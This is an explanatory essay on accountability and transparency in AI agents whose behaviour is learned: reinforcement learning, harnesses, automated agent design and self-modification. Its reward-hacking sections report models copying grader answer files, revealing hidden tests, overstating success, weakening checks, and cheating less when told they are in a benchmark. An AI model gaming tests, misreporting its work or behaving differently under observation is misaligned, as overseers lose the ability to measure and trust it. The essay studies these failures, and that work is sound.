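# Accountability and transparency in AI agents whose behaviour is learned

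## What it means for an agent's behaviour to be learned

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Examples range from a thermostat, which only just meets the definition, to a program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and issues a refund. People can build an agent by writing down what it should do in each situation, or by setting up an optimisation process that tries many ways of acting, scores the results and keeps what scores well. In learning-based design, such a process determines part of the agent's behaviour.

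If no person wrote an agent's behaviour, the people who built the agent may be unable to explain why it went wrong, and a customer it harmed may find that nobody has to answer for the harm. Whether this worry is sound depends on what people decided, what they left to the optimiser, and what records remain of each.

### The parts of an agent

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent repeatedly receives an observation from its environment and responds with an action. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A reward function converts outcomes into a number that the learner tries to maximise. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, give the example of a robot that learns to run because it earns reward for every second it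 stays upright, without anyone prescribing the movements. The specification is everything that people fix before learning starts: what the agent can observe, its available actions, the rewards, the time horizon (how far ahead results count) and the training environment.

Language models brought a wider use of the word "agent". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, defines an agent as a model plus everything around it that lets it act and not just respond. Engineers now mostly call the program around the model a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the popularity of the formula "agent = model + harness" to articles Trivedy wrote for LangChain in early 2026, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula. *Natural-Language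 Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what the harness controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, where information is stored for later use and when the work may stop. A model on its own only produces text, so when it writes a request for a refund, the harness makes the payment.

Usage of "scaffolding" and "harness" is still loose. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, whereas Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes that a harness must have four things: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; a set of tools for perceiving and changing something outside the model; active management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys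 its instructions. The last condition matters a good deal for accountability, because a model might ignore a prompt telling it never to refund more than $100, but code that blocks larger payments would still stop the refund.

Macedo's definition does not require any learning in the harness. An agent with an entirely hand-written harness still has plenty of learned behaviour, because training determined how the model responds to the text it receives.

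### Four ways to build the same refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer asks for a refund on headphones she bought 34 days ago. The agent refuses, and she wants to know why.

The shop could have used hand-written rules. Its managers would decide that refunds stop after 30 days, and a programmer would write a line of code that refuses refunds on older orders. If a refund were refused, anyone with access to the program and the order could find that line, see that the order was 34 days old, and ask the managers why they chose 30. If a shop has accumulated four thousand rules over fifteen years, their combined effect may be hard to understand even when each rule is clear, but a patient programmer can still find the reason for a refusal.

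When a policy is trained by reinforcement learning, people write only the specification. The agent observes the age and price of the order, the customer's past purchases and the text of her complaint. It can refund, refuse, offer a voucher or pass the case to a human. It earns a point for each conversation that closes without a further complaint, less the money it pays out. The learner then practises on simulated customers and adjusts the network's weights until the reward goes up. Gilbert and colleagues stress that the method works "without needing an initial definition of 'good' behavior", so nobody at the shop has to state when a refund is due, and nobody decided that 34 days was too late. Perhaps customers with few past orders seldom complained again in training when the agent refused their late requests. The customer's lawyer can learn from the specification what the shop wanted to maximise.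 She can also read the weights, but there may be millions of them, and none is the reason for the refusal. She needs an explanation that is more specific than the specification and less detailed than the weights.

She might also suspect that the policy earns its points by wearing customers down until they give up. That would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what people wanted the measure to capture. Gilbert and colleagues see the main risk of reinforcement learning in how the task is specified, because a policy can be optimal for the task as its designers described it and still miss their purpose.

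Automated agent design changes the harness and leaves the underlying model as it is. A search, usually run by a language model, writes and tests new agent designs. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes fifteen attempts at this. In each, it picks an earlier version of the harness, a coding agent rewrites that version after consulting the scores and logs of previous runs, and the new version runs on a set of practice tasks. The system then selects the version with the best practice score. One of the paper's benchmarks, TAU2-bench, is similar to the refund case. Anthropic describes it as a test in which one model plays a customer and the agent deals with matters such as retail support and airline bookings. On test tasks that were not used in the search, success rose from 63.98% with the benchmark's own reference harness to 81.83% with the selected one.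 People chose the tasks, the scoring, the model and the starting code, and the search determined the rest of the harness.

The lawyer has more to read in this case. The harness is ordinary program code, and the archive in HarnessFlow holds every edit, its score, the logs of its runs and the lineage, which records each version's parent and the change that produced it. She might find that the seventh version added a check on orders older than a month and scored better than its parent, but she won't find a person who thought the check was fair. She also can't be sure that the check raised the score, since Hong and colleagues note of a lineage they print for another benchmark that the scores describe whole designs, not the effects of single edits. If the refusal came from the model and not from the check, the code shows her only what the model was given as input.

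Finally, the shop could let the agent edit itself while it serves customers. Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own harness, memory or weights and that later versions keep. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) sorts the parts that can change into model, memory, tools and workflow. It describes a service agent that stores past cases, picks up a correlation between refunds and good ratings, and starts offering refunds that nobody requested. Most of the paper's results on this effect rest on memories that the researchers wrote themselves, so they are better evidence of how models respond to such a memory than of how often a working agent would build one. The woman with the headphones may have met the reverse, an agent whose memory held a series of cases that closed quickly after a firm refusal. People at the shop wrote the first version of the agent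 and the procedure for updating it. The rest came from the reactions of earlier customers, which nobody selected as suitable lessons. The lawyer can read the agent's current memory and code, but the refusal came from the version running that day, which she can examine only if the shop kept a copy.

### Accountability and its neighbours

People use "accountability" for almost anything they like in an institution. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, compared the word to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposed a much narrower meaning. For Bovens, an actor is accountable to a forum when the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, an audit office, a parliament, a superior or even a journalist. The consequences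 can be informal, and they can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can expose a failure for others to act on. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

In the refund case, the actor is the shop, and the forum might be a consumer ombudsman or a small-claims court. The agent is a poor candidate for the actor because, although a language model can generate a paragraph defending the refusal, it has no money or post to lose. Bovens's actors are people and organisations, and keeping to that usage directs attention to who must answer to whom. It also separates accountability from control, which includes orders, incentives and laws that steer conduct in advance. The $100 block on payments is a form of control, while having to defend it to an ombudsman is a form of accountability.

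Engineers sometimes use "accountability" in a narrower sense. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as accountable when an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. This definition covers the forum's judgement but omits the actor's duty to justify itself and the possibility that anyone will face consequences, so a system could meet it without meeting Bovens's.

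Transparency is the availability of information about how people built a system, what it does and who runs it. Bovens regards it as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since information can be public without any particular forum scrutinising it. Interpretability is how well a person can understand how the system reaches its decisions. The shop could publish its training code and every weight of its reinforcement-learning policy, and still nobody could say why 34 days was too late. The program with four thousand rules involves no learning, but it is also transparent without being interpretable, because its code is open and nobody can follow it.

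Auditability means leaving enough reliable evidence for an outsider to reconstruct and check what happened. It depends more on the details of record-keeping than on insight into the model. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a call to a database but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor can see the action but cannot reconstruct it. They also show that one missing field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable. If the shop requires human approval for certain refusals and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot determine from the other entries whether the agent complied. An auditable agent can still be uninterpretable, because a perfect log may show that it looked up the order, received the figure 34 and refused, without showing why the figure mattered. Many language models also produce a chain of thought, the text in which a model works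 through a problem before it answers or acts. This text reads like an explanation of why the agent acted, but separate evidence is needed to establish whether the explanation is accurate.

A system is trustworthy when evidence justifies relying on it for a stated use. Popularity with users is different, since they may well trust a courteous agent that is often wrong. The evidence has to include repeated trials, because the same agent can behave differently on the same task. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A shop could gather enough evidence to be confident in its refund agent without knowing anything about how the agent decides.

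Now suppose that the agent is opaque and the shop pays for every error, giving customers who are wrongly refused their money and something for the trouble. On Bovens's definition, payment alone does not make the shop accountable, since it must also explain and justify its own conduct. The shop can explain why it chose that reward function, how it tested the agent and what it did after the first complaints, even if it cannot explain a single refusal. So the shop can be accountable even when the agent is quite opaque, although the customer still has no way of knowing what would have changed the answer.

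### The concern as a chain of claims

Distinguishing these terms separates the concern about learning-based design into a series of claims, each of which depends on the one before. People specify less of the agent's behaviour, so they foresee less of it. They can therefore explain less of it, which makes it harder for forums to hold them to account. Each claim needs its own evidence, and most discussions of the subject would be clearer if writers said which claim they meant.

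The claim that people specify less when behaviour is learned is partly true by definition, because learning-based design means leaving something to an optimiser. How much they leave to it in real products could be measured by going through an agent's decisions and checking which ones trace back to something a person wrote. But "less" may be too simple a word, because the designers Gilbert and colleagues describe write little about conduct and a great deal about rewards, observations and time horizons. People still make decisions that shape the agent's conduct, but the effects of those decisions are harder to see.

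Whether people foresee less of a learned agent's behaviour than of a rule-based agent's is an empirical question. A researcher could ask the builders of each kind of agent to predict its conduct in new cases, then compare their accuracy. Anecdotes are easier to find than such comparisons. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem from TAU2-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution but failed the test as written. The people who wrote the test had evidently not foreseen this. But this is a single, harmless case, and rule-based programs surprise their programmers too. People can also learn to predict an agent's behaviour by testing it, even if nobody specified that behaviour. A shop that has run its agent on ten thousand past requests knows a lot about how it will treat the next ordinary one, whether its behaviour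 was learned or programmed. Testing helps less with unusual requests, and least with an agent that modifies itself, because the agent may have changed since the shop tested it.

An experiment can also test the claim about explanation. Researchers can give someone an explanation of the refusal, then see whether that person can predict what the agent would have done had the order been 29 days old. The claim does not follow automatically from a lack of foresight, since an edit to a harness can have effects that surprise everybody but are easy to understand once somebody reads the edit. How good an explanation has to be is partly a normative question. An engineer hunting for a fault and a customer preparing an appeal need different things, and measurement cannot settle whose need should set the standard.

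The last claim, about holding people to account, mixes empirical and normative questions the most. It is a factual question whether ombudsmen and courts get fewer answers, or reach fewer verdicts, when the disputed behaviour was learned. The difficulty is older than machine learning. Bovens discusses the problem of many hands, in which so many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Forums may respond by holding to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Learning seems likely to affect these approaches unequally. Holding the organisation to account should work much as before, because it does not require finding out which employee did what. Proportionate individual accountability does require this, and is much harder when a search program wrote the line in question.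 This is awkward because Bovens considers individual accountability far more adequate morally.

Some philosophers hold that nobody can fairly be made to bear the consequences of conduct they could neither control nor foresee, and they call this a responsibility gap. We can use tests of prediction and explanation to establish how often people are in that position, but not to decide what we owe the customer when they are.

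## How reinforcement learning produces behaviour that nobody wrote

The shop wrote a specification for its refund agent, and a reinforcement learning program used it to produce a policy. That program can be quite short, and every line of it can be clear. Following it through a single conversation helps show why none of those lines instructed the agent to refuse the woman with the headphones.

### One turn of the loop

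The agent receives an observation of the order and the complaint. The policy gives each available action a probability, the agent picks an action according to those probabilities, and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. In the usual notation, π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o, and θ is the weights of the network that computes it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) applies the same scheme to a chatbot. The observation is as much of the conversation as the model can take in at once, the action is the text of its reply, and the reward might come from users clicking a thumbs-up.

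An action can pay off much later, so the learner does not judge it by the next reward alone. It tries to increase the discounted return, a weighted sum of all the rewards from that moment on:

G = r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + g³·r₃ + …

The discount factor g lies between 0 and 1. At g = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its value and a reward ten steps away for about a third.

When the conversation ends, the learner adjusts the weights. One of the simplest rules for doing so, a policy-gradient update, looks like this:

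θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | o)

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the action the agent just took more likely. A large return moves the weights further in that direction, and a negative return moves them the other way. The step size α is a small number that keeps any single conversation from changing the weights too much.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy has a single weight, θ, and refuses each customer with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). The weight starts at 0, so the agent refuses half the time. It refuses a customer, she does not complain again, and the return is 1. For this policy, the last factor is one minus the probability of refusing, or 0.5. With α = 0.1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.05, and the probability of refusing the next customer rises from 50% to about 51.2%. If the return had been −1, that probability would have fallen to about 48.8%. The calculation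 includes no term for fairness or for the reason she stopped complaining.

A real policy may have millions of weights, and the same weights serve every customer, so an update after a dispute about a toaster slightly changes the odds of each action in a conversation about headphones. If the agent greeted a customer politely, asked for her order number and then refused her, and the conversation scored well, the update makes all three actions more likely, whichever of them helped. Over many conversations, the changes to actions that made no difference tend to cancel out, though less reliably for situations that were rare in training, such as a late request from a customer with few past orders. The program contains one line that updates the weights after every conversation, but nothing in it refers to the thirty-fourth day.

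OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a case of this kind in models that millions of people use. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI traced much of the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which it had unknowingly given high rewards to such metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the prompt of OpenAI's coding tool eventually included a written instruction not to mention goblins unless they were relevant.

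### How far ahead the agent looks

Even a technical setting such as the discount factor can reverse what an agent does. Gilbert and colleagues' running example is a video app, for which total watch time is the natural reward.

Suppose that such a service can show a user one of two videos. Video A, perhaps a sensational clip, is worth 5 in the first session and 1 in each later one. Video B, perhaps an episode of a decent series, is worth 3 in every session. The later rewards from A add up to g + g² + g³ + …, which equals g/(1−g), so A's return is 5 + g/(1−g). B's return is 3/(1−g).

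| Discount factor g | Return from A | Return from B | Video with the higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | A |
| 0.2 | 5.25 | 3.75 | A |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | tie |
| 0.9 | 14 | 30 | B |

The users, videos and reward are the same in every row. A number that users never see determines which video they get, and the engineer who set it may have been thinking only about how smoothly training ran.

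The row for g = 0 describes a system that optimises only for the immediate result. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues point out that supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels from people or records, is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a time horizon of one step and accuracy as the reward. A service that predicts which clip a user will watch now, and then shows it, will choose A.

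### Four kinds of design choice

Gilbert and colleagues call the decision about how far ahead an agent should plan "scoping the horizon". It is one of four kinds of design choice in their typology, which links each kind to a characteristic risk. A self-driving car with too short a horizon may slam on its brakes just before every stop sign. If the horizon is too long, it may crawl far below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a jam several miles away. They associate this choice with the risk of "inappropriate flow", where information passes between people or roles that social norms would keep apart. An agent that plans further ahead needs more information about people's lives. For example, a recommender that tries to anticipate when someone will log off has to track how long that person lingers on each item.

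Designers also define the reward. They usually have to reward something they can measure in place of what they care about, and they may add intermediate rewards because a driving agent rewarded only at the end of a long trip will learn slowly. Both practices risk reward hacking, in which the agent earns the reward without doing what the designers intended.

Pruning information means leaving out observations or actions so that the agent can learn at all. A car could follow the eyes of pedestrians at the kerb to predict who will cross, or it could keep a standard distance from everyone, which is far easier to train. Gilbert and colleagues link this choice to regulatory capture, which normally means that an industry gains control of the agency that supervises it. They extend the term to a company whose choice of sensors displaces public authority. If a fleet of cars that ignores gestures and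 glances comes to dominate a city, pedestrians lose a way of negotiating a crossing, and officials may redesign the streets to suit the cars.

The remaining choice is to train several agents together, so that each learns to respond to the others. This could run into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once others adapt to it. The agents might adapt to each other's policies faster than any regulator could intervene, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when the market briefly lost about a trillion dollars.

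The typology works better as a list of questions to ask a designer than as a set of findings, because much of its support is hypothetical and some comes from outside reinforcement learning. The white paper itself describes Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone, which illustrates pruning, as an example from supervised learning, and it presents the flash crash as a warning of what learning agents might do. The pairs are also likely to be less distinct in practice. In the video example, a badly chosen horizon produces something very like reward hacking.

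Gilbert and colleagues locate the main risks of reinforcement learning in the specification, and those of supervised learning in the outputs. If a supervised model screens loan applications, an auditor can collect its decisions and check whether they are accurate and fair. A reinforcement learner has no list of correct actions to check against. Braking gently at a junction can be judged correct or incorrect only once somebody has defined good driving, which they do in the specification. Regulators should therefore examine the specification before release as well as the conduct afterwards.

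The contrast is one of degree, however, because supervised models also learn from stand-ins for what people want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia. The model did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The fault was in the choice of training data, which is a kind of specification. People usually discover a fault in a reward function by watching what the agent does, so outputs matter in reinforcement learning too.

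### Scoring well without doing the job

Of the four risks, reward hacking has by far the most evidence. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI, retells early cases that DeepMind researchers collected in 2020. In a boat-racing game, an agent sped in circles picking up power-ups and never completed the race. Another agent, which had to grab a ball with a digital claw, learned to hover the claw in front of the ball, which fooled the human judging it. The agents found these tricks more or less by accident, and the tricks persisted because they scored well.

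An agent built on a language model can read files and run commands, which gives it more opportunities to exploit shortcuts. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave thirteen models multi-step computing tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. One task was to search a large log for certain identifiers, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 finished in two steps by listing the folder's contents, finding a file of answers meant for the grading program, and copying them. The share of runs in which a model exploited a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

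Thaman also compared R1-Zero, a base model trained directly by reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training but later learned mainly from worked examples. V3's rate was 0.6%. This comes close to testing whether reinforcement learning itself causes the problem, but the two models differ in all their later training, so Thaman claims only an association. The samples are also small. Each model faced 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so a rate of 0.6% represents very few runs.

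Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure how capable an agent is. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests.

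The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores such runs. If METR counts them as failures, as it normally does, Sol's time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the time horizon exceeds 270 hours. If it discards them, too little data remains on the long tasks, and the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. Sol's behaviour is the same in all three calculations, so the more than twentyfold difference between the lowest and highest estimates comes from the scoring rule, which people have to choose.

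Sol was not learning from METR's scores, so the runs show a disposition it already had, rather than reward hacking during training. METR thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often a model cheats. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

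Later figures vary widely between models. By early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios, gave 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash from the same tracker. So a high rate is not inevitable in a current model. But the rates also depend on the test, so a model's rate of reward hacking means little unless the test is named. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, while CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, puts its probability of cheating at 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The figure is about 30% on an unfinished benchmark described in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026).

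Some models may also behave better when they can tell that they are being tested. Peralice placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, low rates of misbehaviour on recognisable tests will understate how often an agent misbehaves at work. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to catch. It would be more concerned about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

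There is less evidence from ordinary use. Rogero cites an August 2026 analysis in which the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. At that rate, a company that runs thousands of sessions a week would see such cases every day.

### When learning continues after release

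In the refund example, training stopped before the first real customer arrived. Other systems keep learning after that point, and Gilbert and colleagues use a thermostat to distinguish three kinds of feedback. Control feedback follows a fixed rule, as when an ordinary thermostat turns on the furnace because the room is cold. Behavioural feedback changes the rule. A smart thermostat may, for instance, start switching the furnace on earlier after a week in which the temperature swung too much. Exogenous feedback happens outside what the designers modelled, as when the household gets used to finer control and changes its idea of a comfortable room, which shifts the load on the local grid.

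Once behavioural feedback is running, each customer's reactions become training data for the next version of the policy, so customers no longer interact with the version that the company tested. Gilbert and colleagues ask, but do not answer, who is responsible if someone starts watching violent extremist videos and the system learns to recommend nothing else. Neither the engineers who chose watch time as the reward nor the viewer who clicked on the videos chose that outcome.

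The problem gets harder when the system changes the people it learns from. Suppose the video service also has a video C, which is worth only 1 in the first session but 4 in each later one, because people who watch it come back more compulsively. Its return is 1 + 4g/(1−g). At g = 0.2 the return is 2, and the service will never choose C. At g = 0.9 it is 37, which beats B's 30, and C overtakes B as soon as g exceeds two thirds. A longer horizon steered the service away from A's superficial appeal, but an even longer one rewards it for altering users' habits. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because the learner only has to try C on enough people and register what follows. If the reward is watch time, the learner also cannot distinguish a loyal viewer from a compulsive one, since both produce the same number.

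Gilbert and colleagues feared in 2022 that recommenders using reinforcement learning could do this, but said that the large platforms still relied mostly on supervised models. They also acknowledged that a supervised system can develop these feedback loops if its owners keep retraining it on fresh data. In their later paper, they mention predictive policing, where software sends more patrols to areas with more recorded arrests, and the patrols then record more arrests there. They conclude that a document written once, at release, cannot describe such a system, and propose a regularly updated one, which they call a Reward Report.

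An agent can also pick up habits while its weights stay fixed if it remembers earlier attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it and memory carried over between games. Three of the five models discovered the solution in at least some runs, often only after winning and losing several games. After using it once, a model almost always used it again, though some of that persistence may reflect runs that were prone to cheating from the start. The delay makes testing harder, because a test that stopped after one game would usually have found no cheating.

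### How far a readable specification helps

A defender of learning-based design can reply that people should examine the specification, which anybody can read, rather than the unreadable policy. The specification may be far shorter than the four thousand rules of the old refund program, and it shows the shop's priorities more explicitly than those rules did. Someone who knows the discount factor and the value of each video can work out by hand what the video service will show.

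Reading the specification can also lead to repairs. The problem in Thaman's log task was that the agent could open a folder that only the grading program needed. When Thaman closed off shortcuts of this kind, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

The reply explains the shop's aims well but is less useful for predicting conduct. In the video example, the specification contains the discount factor but not the values 5, 1 and 3. These values describe how viewers respond, and the service learns them by trial. With a different audience, the same specification would lead to a different video.

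A specification can also be easy to read and still have a loophole that is hard to see. Gilbert and colleagues describe an agent that has to get through a maze and whose reward is minus the squared distance to the goal. The agent can score well by going around the maze. The formula fits on one line and contains no mistake, so a reader would find the problem only by thinking about the maze and noticing that the agent can go outside it. In Thaman's log task, the written instructions were also clear, but they never mentioned the file that o3 copied. The environment is part of the specification, and it is usually much too large for a reader to check for every possible shortcut.

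Even the reward can be unreadable. When designers cannot define a good answer, they may train a second network to score answers and use its scores as the reward. According to Rogero, OpenAI did this for the Nerdy personality. Nobody had written a rule into that network to reward mentions of goblins, and OpenAI looked for the cause only once the mentions had become hard to miss.

Telling a model in plain words what is intended has a poor record. Rogero reprints figures that METR published in 2025 for a task on which a model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, and 70% with the two most successful wordings. Rogero gives no sample sizes, so the differences between wordings may be noise, but none of them came close to solving the problem. Closing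 loopholes in the environment worked much better for Thaman, although some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, where an honest solution was more difficult to find.

Designers can experiment on the specification as well as read it. In an ablation study, they remove one part of the reward, train the agent again and compare the two policies to see whether that part has an outsized influence. Gilbert and colleagues caution that several definitions of the reward may pass such tests, and that the choice between them depends on what the designers think they are building. Someone training a robot to wash dishes, for example, has to decide whether the job is more like designing a dishwasher or teaching a child. An ablation also requires the training environment and enough computing power to train the agent again. The shop could therefore use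 one to find out whether its penalty for paying out money caused the late refusals, but a customer's lawyer who had only the written specification could not.

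## How newer agents design part of themselves

Engineers at the refund shop could spend months improving a harness by hand. They might reword the prompts, add a tool that checks delivery dates, or have a second model review each refusal. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, proposed giving this work to a search program. They expect learned designs to eventually outperform hand-made ones, as has happened elsewhere in machine learning. In image recognition, for example, researchers used to specify which visual features a program should look for, until networks that learned their own features did better.

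### The parts of an automated search

Hu and colleagues describe every method of this kind by its search space, its search algorithm and its evaluation function. The search space is the set of designs the method can produce. The search algorithm determines which designs the method tries, and in what order. The evaluation function scores each design.

People choose all of these before the search starts. If the shop's search space contains only the wording of prompts, the search can make the agent blunter or more patient, but it can't give it a new tool. Hu and colleagues prefer a search space of program code, because code can express any prompt, tool or sequence of steps. But a search that can rewrite the shop's whole harness can also delete the line that blocks payments over $100, unless somebody has put that line where the search can't edit it.

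The evaluation function does much the same job as a reward function. If a shop scores designs by the share of complaints they close, the search will favour designs that close more complaints. Hu and colleagues say an evaluation function could also measure cost, speed or safety, but they scored only performance in their own experiments.

A language model that designs agents writes a whole new program at once, so the search takes much larger steps than reinforcement learning does. The model often also describes the idea behind the program.

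### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues built Meta Agent Search, a method in which one language model, called the meta agent, writes other agents. It works inside a framework of fewer than 100 lines of code, which supplies basic functions such as sending a question to a model. To create an agent, it fills in a single function that takes a task and returns an answer.

An archive starts with well-known hand-made designs, such as one that prompts a model to reason step by step before answering. The meta agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent in words, and writes the code. It then reviews its draft twice to check that the idea is new. The program runs the new agent on a set of validation questions, and if the code fails, the meta agent has up to five attempts to repair it. The agent and its score go into the archive, and the next round begins.

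In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 wrote the agents and the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran them. Hu and colleagues ran the search for 30 rounds on each of four subjects, then compared the resulting agents with seven hand-designed ones on questions the search had not used. In maths, the best hand-designed agent scored 39.0% and the best agent from the search scored 53.4%. In reading comprehension, the scores were 65.8 and 79.4 out of 100, with credit for partly correct answers. The gain on graduate-level science questions, from 31.6% to 34.6%, was no larger than the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 had too little scientific knowledge for a better harness to help.

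The maths agents also did well on problems from other collections. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one of them scored 69.5%, while the best hand-designed agent scored 43.6%. This makes it less likely that the search only found tricks that suited one set of questions.

A separate search, on visual logic puzzles, shows how hard it can be to attribute a design to anyone. The best agent generates several solutions, collects criticism from several simulated reviewers, and refines its answers. Hu and colleagues trace this feedback mechanism to three earlier designs, which introduced varied feedback in round 5, reviewers who look for particular qualities such as simplicity in round 11, and simulated human feedback in round 12. They say a later design combined all three.

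El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested how much a meta agent learns from its archive. They compared a version that sees every earlier design with one that sees only the seven hand-made designs it started from and one that sees only the seven highest-scoring designs so far. Averaged over the same four subjects, the best agent scored 52.2 on new questions with the full archive, 55.9 with only the hand-made designs, and 55.2 with only the highest-scoring ones. These are averages of three runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but there is little sign that reading the full archive helped.

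If the shop's search produced a check on orders older than a month, the archive would show which earlier designs the meta agent was given. But El and colleagues' result suggests that the meta agent may have made little use of them, so a record of a model's inputs is weak evidence of where its ideas came from.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The meta agent in Hu and colleagues' search writes new agents but does not itself change. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent edits its own program, so it is both designer and design. The system is named after computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests the result.

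Its archive begins with one simple agent with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. In each iteration, a selection rule picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few working offspring but giving every agent some chance. A language model examines the parent's test logs and proposes one new feature, which the parent then adds to its own code. The child attempts ten coding tasks, and if it shows basic competence, it attempts 50 more. The strongest candidates attempt 200 tasks in total. A child enters the archive as long as it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

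Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations over about two weeks. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems for an agent to fix, the score rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the best descendant. The underlying model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout, so the gain came from the harness. Some of the improvements were mundane. The first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, while a later version could replace a single passage. Other versions made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best one.

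Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A search that kept no archive and always built on the latest version did worse. A search in which the original agent made every edit also did worse, improving early on and then levelling off.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September 2026.

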